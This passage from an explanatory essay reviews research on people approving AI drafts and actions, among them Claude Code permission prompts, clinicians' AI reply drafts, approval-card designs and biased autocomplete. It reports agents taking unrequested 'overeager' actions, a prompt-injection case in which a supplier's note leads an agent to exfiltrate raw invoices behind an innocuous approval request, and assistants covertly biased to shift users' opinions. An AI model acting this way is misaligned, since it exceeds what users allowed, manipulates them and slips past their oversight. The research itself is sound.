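Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have worked differently from the start. Still, one would expect a fall of that size if people gradually stop reading.

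In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weaker evidence that they miss mistakes than it seems, because a perfectly attentive programmer would also approve 97% if that share of the commands were harmless.

Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may well read plans more closely than single commands, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and someone can reject a sound plan because they would rather do the job another way. Neither rate measures how many of the bad requests people caught, so the test with the swapped command matters more.

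It is uncertain how far any of this applies to emails. Maria needs no training to read a reply to her landlord, whereas even a programmer can struggle to read a shell command. But a wrong date in an email looks just like a right one, so it may be harder to notice than the clearly dangerous commands Anthropic chose. The setting was also artificial, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose by clicking Approve.

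Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing that the automated check would replace most prompts by default. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more cautious. It reported that the version of the check in use then missed 17% of 52 overeager actions that Claude had attempted in employees' real sessions. It also said that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviewed every action carefully, though the later test suggests that few people do.

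### Five doctors out of six

Emergency doctors in Seoul caught an easily missed mistake. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) tested a program that drafts discharge notes, the record a hospital makes when a patient leaves. Six doctors worked through 50 past cases in a simulated records system, first writing every note themselves. After an hour's break, they went through the same cases in a different order and edited AI drafts.

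One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed this, and the least experienced doctor left it in.

Six decisions about one invented treatment aren't enough to establish a catch rate, but these doctors plausibly did so well because each had already written a note about the same patient that day and could compare the draft with it. The doctors in Biro's study were reading about their fictional patients for the first time.

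A doctor who has just treated someone has a similar advantage. Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues examined recorded physical examinations in their notes on telephone consultations. A doctor who read that part of the note would know that no examination had happened. Similarly, Maria is more likely to notice when a draft offers the wrong day than when it misstates her rights as a tenant.

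Editing also does more to a text than remove inventions. Song and colleagues had three other doctors rate the notes out of five without knowing who or what had written them. The unedited drafts scored slightly higher than the edited ones for completeness (4.34 against 4.23) and correctness (4.45 against 4.38). The gaps were small, and they were no longer statistically clear when the researchers counted only the first rating of each case. The doctors' edits made the notes more concise, but there is no sign that they made them more accurate on average.

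### Habit

Habitual approval, or approving requests without reading them, develops easily when almost every request is harmless and each one interrupts the user's work. It can also lead people to turn off the requests altogether. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

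Poor approval prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that work with users' files, analysed 290 reports of problems and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions had gone ahead under automatic approval, which some users chose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt hadn't told the user enough. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file, and even a careful reading of the prompt wouldn't show what that code does.

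It is risky for software to infer trust from a user's approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If Maria approves twenty replies in a row but reads only the first five, her assistant might still offer to send later ones without her approval.

### Trust in good drafts

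People can also stop checking because they have come to trust the assistant. Biro and colleagues suggested this explanation for their results, writing that complacency about automation increases with its reliability. Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no planted error, so a doctor might have read several good drafts before reaching a bad one.

If that is right, users catch a smaller share of a model's mistakes as the model improves. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 drafts contain an error and Maria catches 80% of them, so she sends 20 bad emails. A new model makes only 20 errors in 1,000 drafts, but she has relaxed and catches just 30%, so she sends 14. The model makes 80% fewer errors, but the landlord receives only 30% fewer.

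A fluent draft also influences people who do edit it. For five of the six doctors in the Seoul study, the edited notes were closer in wording to the AI drafts than to the notes they had written by hand. Keeping the draft's wording saves effort, but any mistake in the draft stays unless someone removes it.

*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) found that most people learning to write audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is on screen, left some subtle errors in the AI drafts they edited. The subtle errors in the drafts included describing a black circle as being around the yellow centre of a neuron, when it was around the centre of a different part. Editors also added mistakes. One changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup", although the video showed only a red sauce and never identified it.

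### Mistakes that leave nothing to notice

Omissions ought to be especially hard to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this argument about legal drafting. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation and find that the case doesn't exist. But if the draft leaves out an important case, nothing on the page shows that it's missing, and the lawyer can only find it by repeating the research the tool was supposed to do.

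*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures on how often people notice omissions. It reports that doctors in Biro's study caught roughly a quarter to a third of omissions and about the same share of factual errors, though that comparison rests on only four drafts. In another study it cites, clinicians who had the source document beside them found about half of the omissions.

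The difference may be what else the reviewer can see. Biro's doctors had the patient's message as well as the draft, so a doctor could notice that the reply ignored a symptom. A lawyer checking a brief has no document that lists every relevant case. If the landlord asks Maria two questions and the draft answers only one, she can find the gap by rereading his email. But if she has forgotten a dentist's appointment on Thursday, she won't find it in his email or the draft.

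Software could help with the first kind of gap by listing the facts missing from a note. In the same study, Fox and colleagues tested language models as reviewers of clinical notes. When asked in the usual way to compare a note with the transcript, the models could often tell when someone had added or altered a fact, but were little better than chance at noticing a missing one. They improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each in the note. The two best methods still flagged only 24.6% and 36.9% of notes with an omission, and wrongly flagged 2.7% and 6.2% of complete notes.

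A writing assistant could use the same approach by listing the landlord's questions next to the draft and marking which ones the draft answers. Fox and colleagues tested the idea on models, so we don't yet know whether such a list would help people.

### Asking less often

If people stop reading prompts because there are too many, the obvious remedy is to show fewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested one way to do this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including emails, a trip to the airport and purchases. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

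One group approved or denied every action and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the average number of approval prompts from 18 to 10.9. But after adjustment for differences between the actions, this group's blocking rate for unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower.

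Automatic permission caused little of that. Participants in the rules group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide on most of the unrequested actions, and they approved 67% of those. The group that saw every prompt approved 40%. When the assistant wanted to post publicly that the user was travelling, 15 of 31 people in the rules group agreed, compared with 7 of 34 in the other group.

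Perhaps people who had set rules felt that whatever reached them had already been screened, but the experiment didn't test that. Yan also recruited some extra participants only for the rules group, so not everyone was assigned at random. Still, fewer prompts didn't make these people more careful.

Even the group that saw every prompt did far better than Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Yan described each action in plain words and showed people only 18 actions, seven of which they should have refused. Anthropic's testers each had one dangerous command to find, sometimes after dozens of ordinary ones. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but people seem to check more carefully when they regularly find something to reject.

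Another option is to ask about bigger decisions, and the 39% rejection rate for plans makes this attractive. For writing, though, users would still need to check the text itself. Maria might approve a plan that reads "confirm Thursday with the landlord, then tell the flatmate" before either email exists, and she would still need to see both before they went out.

### Putting more on the card

What an approval card shows can matter as much as how often it appears. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless on their own in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is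 right and the filename is unremarkable, so a card that shows only those details gives the user no reason to refuse.

The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval card. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the card showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
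| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would result in | 24.2% | 85.8% |

People approved harmful requests much less often when the cards gave more information. They needlessly refused only slightly more requests, but took about twice as long to decide. Rearranging the facts improved the results further, though that could be chance. Even with the best card, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, although about half of the requests they saw were harmful. Harmful requests would be much rarer in real use, and the results from Claude Code suggest that people would then pay less attention.

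The best kind of card would show Maria her own instruction above the reply. If she had typed "say Thursday works but don't agree to the new rent", she could check the email against that sentence without having to remember it.

### Highlights and sources

Highlighting can speed up checking by showing people where to look. *HoT* (2025) had people judge whether a language model's answers to maths and reading problems were correct. They worked faster when the answers highlighted key facts. But the paper cites earlier research in which poor highlights made people less accurate. If an assistant highlights "Thursday" in Maria's reply but the mistake is in the next sentence, the highlight may draw her attention away from it.

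Citations can reassure people who never check them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) describes a website that answered visitors' questions with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others taken at random from earlier questions. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. People who checked the citations reported less trust. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that people often don't check sources that appear as links.

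Showing people the relevant passage itself helps more. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared aids for people verifying AI answers against a PDF. Some saw passages retrieved from the document, some saw an explanation written by a language model, and others had only the PDF. Both aids made people faster, but those who read the explanations relied on the answers more and were worse at spotting wrong ones. The retrieved passages worked well for simple checks, while the whole document may be better for complicated ones.

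According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. This may be why people skip links, which take effort to follow. An explanation is easy to read, but it comes from the same kind of system as the answer and may repeat its mistake. A passage quoted from the original message is easy to read and independent of the answer. A writing assistant could place the landlord's own words, "Thursday morning", beside the sentence that agrees to them.

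### Making the user answer first

A stricter remedy is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. For example, it might ask them to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that such steps reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, but people tended to like the more effective designs less. The steps most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

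Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. None of the three forcing functions tested reduced the influence of the AI's recommendations. They failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the most likely to click Approve without reading.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report the closest test for writing assistants in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a meeting. For each task, an AI presented a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate flaw. Before giving a final verdict, one group only had to click Proceed. A second had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan,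 a third had to say what would happen if a crucial step failed or changed, and a fourth answered both kinds of question.

The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and the group that answered what-if questions accepted the most. This was the only statistically significant difference in accepting flawed drafts. The assumptions group did not do reliably better than the people who just clicked Proceed.

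A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, conflicts with the raw results. As published, it puts the assumptions group's odds of a correct verdict at less than half the Proceed group's, although the assumptions group had the highest raw accuracy. It also shows people judging the flawed drafts more accurately than the sound ones, the opposite of the raw finding, so the published labels may be reversed. If they are, the questions about assumptions worked better than the simpler comparison suggests.

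Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful than the questions about assumptions, even though they approved more flawed drafts when given the what-if questions. A company that chose between the two by surveying its users would probably have picked the less effective one.

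## How much time and usefulness does approval cost?

Checking a draft takes time, which reduces the time an assistant saves. If Maria needs 70 seconds to write to her landlord herself, and 60 to read, check and correct the assistant's version, she saves ten seconds. Hospitals have some of the best measurements of this trade-off, because doctors and nurses answer patients' messages in software that logs when they open, start and send each reply.

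### How clinicians answer from a draft

Many hospitals let patients write to their doctors through a portal, a secure website linked to their medical records. Since 2023, some have used a drafting feature from Epic Systems, which makes medical record software. When a message arrives, a language model sorts it into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medicines or paperwork. A second model then drafts a reply using the patient's message, details from the medical record, such as allergies, and instructions for that category.

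The clinician sees the draft with the patient's message and chooses either "Start with Draft", which puts the draft into the reply box for editing, or "Start Blank Reply", which opens an empty box. The clinician has to send the reply in either case, so this is a draft-only assistant.

The logs record reading time and writing time separately. Reading time runs from when the clinician opens the message to when they choose how to reply, so it covers the patient's message and often the draft. Writing time runs from that choice until the clinician sends the reply.

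### The first pilots

Two Californian university hospitals tested the feature in the summer of 2023. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared five weeks with drafts to an earlier five weeks without them for 162 clinicians at Stanford. When a draft was available, clinicians started from it in 20% of replies on average. In primary care, pharmacists did so in 44% of replies, and doctors and other prescribers in 15%. The time clinicians spent on replies did not change measurably.

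*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) compared 52 volunteer doctors in San Diego, randomly assigned to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, with 70 colleagues who did not have the feature. Across 10,679 replies, reading time was 21.8% longer with the drafts, and the replies were 17.9% longer. Writing time fell by 5.9%, which could easily be chance. The extra reading took only a few seconds per message, with the median rising from 26 seconds to 31 in the group that received drafts first.

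Doctors sometimes kept the pleasantries and rewrote the medical advice. In one case, the AI drafted a 103-word reply telling a patient that the hospital might consider an X-ray or physiotherapy for a painful elbow. The doctor kept the sentence welcoming an improvement in the patient's knee, explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury, and asked to examine the elbow first. The final reply was 59 words.

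Clinicians at Stanford nevertheless felt less burdened. Their average score for mental load fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale. But only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and the pilot had no comparison group, so part of the drop may reflect enthusiasm for a new tool.

The results of later studies are mostly consistent with these pilots. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real use, clinicians seldom used the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. Time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians felt the drafts lightened their work. An earlier review, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), includes a trial in which clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.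 In another trial, 72% of the clinicians surveyed thought drafts could reduce their mental load, but only 41% thought drafts could reduce their time on messages.

### Drafts for messages that nobody answered

A large New York health system used the feature for longer. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) analysed the logs of 75 staff there from October 2023 to August 2024. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts overall, and the share rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved its instructions to the model. Doctors preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones.

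According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the median response time was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, a difference of 24 seconds, or about 7%. Staff chose which drafts to use, so they may have used them mainly for easier messages. The figure also excludes time spent reading drafts that staff rejected.

The time staff spend looking at drafts they don't use could matter a great deal, because the system drafted a reply to every message and 80% of the messages received no response. A patient who writes only to say thank you, for example, may not need a reply. Suppose that staff answer 200 of 1,000 messages and use the draft for 19.4% of those answers. They would use 39 drafts and save 24 seconds on each, or about 16 minutes in total. Glancing at each of the other 961 drafts for one second would use up those 16 minutes. Mandal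 and colleagues did not report how long such glances took, so the real loss could be smaller or much larger.

The hospital could address this problem by predicting which messages need an answer, as Google did for Smart Reply. A model that writes better replies would not solve it, since even a perfect reply is useless if the message needs no answer.

### Less typing, more reading

Clinicians at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, started from the draft far more often, but they saved no time either. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians between March and June 2024. It was the first such study in a hospital that does not work in English.

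The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of their replies, but in more than half of those they replaced nearly all of it. Only 227 replies, a quarter of the total, matched the draft by at least 10% on a measure of shared words. The median times were:

| How the clinician replied | Replies | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank box | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| From the draft, with under 10% matching | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
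| From the draft, with at least 10% matching | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

Clinicians who kept some of the draft spent 14 seconds less on writing than those who started with a blank box, but 19 seconds more on reading. Their total time was four seconds shorter, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The parts do not add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median. Replies in which the clinician started from the draft but replaced most of it had the longest median time.

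Clinicians who started with a blank box also had the draft on screen, and some may have read part of it before rejecting it. The comparison therefore can't show how quickly they would have answered if the hospital had never offered drafts.

The time may also have gone into a different kind of reply. Replies that kept some of the draft had a median of 54 words, against 34 for those written from scratch. The clinician achieved more in the same time if the extra words reassured a patient or answered another question, but only gave the patient more to read if they were padding. The researchers did not ask clinicians or patients which length they preferred.

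Usage also varied between departments. Ear, nose and throat specialists started from the draft in 93% of replies, compared with 30% for gastroenterologists. The model received the same instructions for every specialty, so its drafts may have suited some kinds of question better than others.

### How much a clinician would have to change

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much editing work AI drafts would save. The Dartmouth College team collected about 146,000 patient messages and clinicians' replies from a rural American hospital system. They set aside 144,000 for training models and evaluated drafts on 700 test cases.

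The evaluation compares each draft with a reply that a clinician wrote to the same message. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. A standard formula combines them into one score:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose a draft has ten sentences, the clinician's own reply has five, and two sentences in the draft match two in the reply. Precision is 0.2, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.27. Seegmiller and colleagues would interpret this as a 27% reduction in editing.

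On 100 test cases with partly artificial messages, the best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26 when its instructions described the elements of a good reply. A much smaller model that the team trained scored 0.25. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored only 0.24. Clinicians evidently differ a lot in what they would write, so even a model that wrote like an excellent doctor might score poorly against a colleague's reply.

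The 26% is therefore a rough guide to effort. It doesn't directly measure time, and no clinician used these drafts to answer a real patient. The score counts deleting a sentence as the same amount of work as writing one, although deleting is usually quicker. It also assumes that clinicians would edit each draft into the reply they would have written alone, but they might accept a different one.

Some omissions may matter more than the score suggests. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the smaller models did so in 2% of drafts when they had no special instructions. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who took medicine for acid reflux and reported persistent nausea. The AI draft suggested changing her diet, while her doctor asked whether she might be pregnant.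 That question takes a few seconds to type, but the doctor has to think of it without help from the draft.

The commercial models in this study date from 2025, and newer ones may generate better questions. But unless they learn an individual doctor's preferences, they still can't predict which of two acceptable replies that doctor would choose.

### Suggested replies in customer support

Suggested replies have produced clearer gains in customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a large software company, most of whom worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses. An AI assistant followed each chat and suggested replies that the agents could use, edit or ignore. The agents received access at different times, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare those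 who already had the assistant with those who did not.

With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved the most, by about 30%. Agents with two months' experience using it performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience working without it. The most skilled and experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

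Agents who followed the suggestions more closely gained more, and agents followed them more closely over time. This does not prove that following more suggestions would help everyone, because agents who received better suggestions had more reason to follow them.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new customer service agents an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Agents could send the suggested text with one click, copy and edit it, or ignore it. They sent unedited suggestions in 17.1% of chats and edited ones in 4.4%. About 18% of the agents given the assistant never used it, while 6% used it in every chat.

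Access to the assistant reduced the time needed to identify a problem by 7.9%, but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%, or about five seconds of an average of nearly eight minutes. Customers gave slightly higher ratings, but they came back with the same problem just as often.

The effects varied widely between agents. Access to the assistant raised the average rating by 0.81 points on a five-point scale among the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings, but lowered it by 0.28 points among the fifth with the highest. When these top agents used suggestions, they spent longer in other customers' chats and took longer to reply. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well.

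Support agents may gain more than doctors because they more often need help with the answer itself. A new agent might not know why a customer can't log in, so a good suggestion saves the time it would take to find out. A doctor who already knows what to tell a patient saves only some typing. Agents at the software company apparently learned from the assistant's suggestions, since they remained more productive than before even when it was temporarily out of service.

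The software company's assistant also made no suggestion when it had too little training data for a situation. The company's agents therefore had fewer poor suggestions to read than if the assistant had always made a suggestion, as the New York system did.

### Which costs come from the consent gate?

Few studies compare the same assistant with and without requiring the user's approval. The hospital studies compared replies with and without AI drafts, but clinicians had to send every reply themselves. Alibaba's agents also decided what to send, whether or not they had the assistant. These studies can show whether drafts save time, but not how much more time people would save if the assistant sent messages without asking.

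To measure how much time approval takes, researchers could let an assistant send a random selection of low-risk messages, such as appointment confirmations, and ask for approval of the rest. They would need to count all the time people spent on each message, including any spent correcting mistakes afterwards.

A worked example can at least separate the different costs. Suppose Maria's reply to the landlord is 40 words long, and she can type it in a minute or read it in 12 seconds. The assistant takes five seconds to write a draft, and she has to check her calendar whichever way she replies. The timings, in seconds, are invented:

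| | By hand | Good draft | Draft that needs repair | Useless draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the draft | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reading the draft | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Switching to the calendar and back | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Checking that Thursday is free | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Writing or editing | 60 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Clicking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **71** | **28** | **58** | **89** |

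If the assistant sent the good draft without asking, Maria would save the 18 seconds she spends waiting, reading and clicking. She could save another ten by not checking her calendar, but she would then have to trust the assistant to know whether she was free. The approval step therefore takes her between 18 and 28 seconds, including one second for the click.

The 30 seconds of editing result from the faulty draft, not the approval step. Without that step, the landlord would receive the faulty version, and Maria might need longer to write a second email than to correct the first. If the draft is useless, she spends 18 seconds on the assistant and then writes the email she would have written without it.

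Designers can therefore save her more time by improving the drafts than by making approval easier. Removing the click would save one second per email. If one draft in ten changed from useless to good, she would save about six seconds per email on average.

Waiting matters less if the assistant writes the draft before the user needs it. When Epic measured the delay in San Diego on one day in January 2024, drafts appeared an average of 55 seconds after the patient's message. If a draft took more than four minutes, the doctor saw the message without one. A doctor who opened the message an hour later did not wait for the draft, but Maria does if she asks for one and watches it appear.

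Short texts also take less time to approve. Alibaba's assistant offered only a line or two, and agents took about six to eight seconds to decide what to do with a suggestion. But they may not have checked the suggestions very carefully. The lowest-rated agents used suggestions in 40.4% of chats where the assistant's diagnosis matched the problem they later recorded, and in 37.0% of chats where it didn't. The highest-rated agents were only slightly more selective.

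Approval takes longer when the request interrupts other work, because the user has to switch between windows. If an approval card appears while Maria is writing a report, she has to leave the report, deal with the card and then find her place again. Batching ten cards that would otherwise be spread over an afternoon reduces ten interruptions to one. This saves switching time, but she still has the same amount to read, and the replies are delayed.

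Having users read less is riskier. Fuller approval cards, like those Hossain and colleagues tested, take longer to read but help people refuse harmful requests. An approval step that takes almost no time may be quick only because the user isn't reading.

### People misjudge when they want a draft

An assistant would waste less of Maria's time if it wrote drafts only when she wanted them. It could ask her when that is, but her answer might be wrong. For *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 people who regularly handled email at work. Participants compared pairs of imaginary email situations and chose the one they would rather have AI help with. The situations varied in urgency, writing effort, the importance of the sender, and whether the email was routine.

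Over 750 choices, participants tended to want help with emails that took more effort to write. Urgency by itself made no measurable difference, but when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first, narrowly ahead of effort. In their written reflections, 66% mentioned urgency and 32% mentioned effort.

The researchers then tested simple rules for predicting which email people would choose. A rule based on the participants' own rankings was right 57.7% of the time, slightly worse than one that gave all four factors equal weight (58.9%). A rule based on their choices was right 61.3% of the time.

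Even the best rule was not very good, since always guessing the more common answer would have been right 55.2% of the time. Its weights also came from choices in the same experiment, so it would probably do worse with new users. The participants never saw a draft, and they might have chosen differently after using one. The experiment gives a good reason not to rely on what users say they want, but not yet a reliable way to predict what they will use.

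A settings page where users choose when to get a draft could therefore make things worse. Maria might tick "urgent emails", get a draft whenever someone needs a quick yes or no, and ignore most of them. Drafting a reply to every email would produce even more drafts that she ignores. Participants often explained their choices by saying that simple replies didn't need AI.

Learning from what users do should work better, but only if the assistant measures the right behaviour. In Groningen, clinicians pressed "Start with Draft" for 529 replies, then replaced nearly all the text in 302 of them. An assistant that learned from button presses would have counted all 529 drafts as successes. The share of the draft that remains in the sent message is more informative, but it doesn't distinguish a good draft from one the user approved without reading.

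The emails that people most want help with can also take the longest to finish. Among the Groningen replies that kept some of the draft, short ones took a median of 117 seconds and long ones took 198 seconds. A long draft may still save more time than a short one because it replaces more writing, but the user has more to check before sending it.

Drafting in advance removes the wait, and an assistant can do it without showing every draft. It could prepare replies in the background and display only a "View draft" button beside each email. Maria could type "Thursday is fine" herself and open a draft when the landlord sends three pages of questions about a new lease. The company would still pay to generate drafts that nobody opened, but Maria wouldn't have to read them.

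## Does accepting a text make it the user's own?

If Maria checks every draft carefully and sends only words she agrees with, American law would probably treat each email as hers. But she may agree with a draft partly because the assistant suggested it, and she may sign it without feeling that she wrote it.

A consent gate controls whether text goes into the user's message and whether the message is sent, but not what the assistant shows her. That hardly matters for a suggestion like "Thursday is fine". But suppose she is writing to the city council about a proposed rent cap. She types "A rent cap would", and the assistant suggests "discourage landlords from making repairs" in grey text after the cursor. If she keeps typing, the suggestion disappears, but she has already read it.

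### Suggestions that argue for one side

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an AI assistant's suggestions change what people write and think. Its 1,506 participants, all in the United States, were asked to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help. The others had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. They could accept each suggestion word by word with the Tab key.

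The researchers deliberately biased the assistant by adding a hidden instruction to each participant's text. It told the model to explain why social media is good for society (508 people) or bad for it (491 people). In early trials the model drifted towards the writer's own opinion, so they repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Of the full sentences the model suggested, 86% supported the intended side.

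Another 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence of the finished posts. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good. Those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Jakesch and colleagues scored each post from −1 (entirely critical) to 1 (entirely favourable). On average, each assistant moved the score 0.29 points towards its own side. Some of this shift was due to convenience, since participants were paid a fixed sum for a short task. The effect was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and took only 11.5% entirely from the suggestions.

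The assistants affected opinions as well as posts. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. It was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. If opinions followed a bell curve, a d of 0.22 would put about 59% of the favourable assistant's users above the control group's average, instead of 50%.

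The effect on the posts was more than twice as large (d = 0.5). Some participants probably wrote things they didn't come to believe, in which case their posts would have misled readers about their views. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) uses "distortions" to mean changes that AI help causes in how readers perceive a writer and the writer's opinions.

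Few participants noticed the bias. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, called its suggestions unbalanced. A user who doesn't notice that an assistant is arguing for one side has no reason to read its drafts more sceptically.

### People who refused every suggestion

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, including Jakesch, ran two follow-up experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

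In the first study, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words at a time, all favouring the tests. A third read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without the assistant. The suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with the group that wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments by themselves can't explain the whole shift.

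About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, but their opinions shifted too. Being able to reject the suggestions didn't protect them from this influence.

These people chose to refuse, so they may have differed from the control group from the start. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true here, the refusers included more opponents of testing than the control group did, which would make a shift in favour of testing harder to detect.

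The second experiment addressed this problem more directly by measuring opinions weeks in advance. It had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who wrote with a biased assistant moved from their earlier position towards the assistant's, while the control group did not.

The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others right after. Neither message reduced the shift. The team had expected the warnings to help because, as Williams-Ceci explains in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, similar warnings can protect people against misinformation. A company that prints "suggestions may be biased" under its text box therefore shouldn't assume it has solved the problem. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better beside each biased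 suggestion, but the experiments didn't test that.

It is still unclear why writing with the assistant changes opinions. People may adjust their views to match what they have written, or infer their views from it. The suggestions may also make arguments for one side easier to remember. Any of these could happen even if the user never accepts a suggestion. Maria might reject the suggested words about repairs but still write her next two sentences about repairs, because the subject is now on her mind.

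These experiments probably show more influence than most users experience, because the researchers told the models to take sides. They also measured opinions soon after the writing, so the effect may fade, or it may build up with daily use. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* points out that the influence may be unimportant in a banal email, but that a biased model used by many people could sway a whole population's position on a policy.

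In both studies, suggestions appeared automatically as people wrote. An assistant could instead wait until Maria asked for a suggestion, so that she also consented to seeing it. She could then form her own view of the rent cap first. Participants in these experiments didn't have that option, so the results don't show how much it would help.

### Signing a text that feels like someone else's

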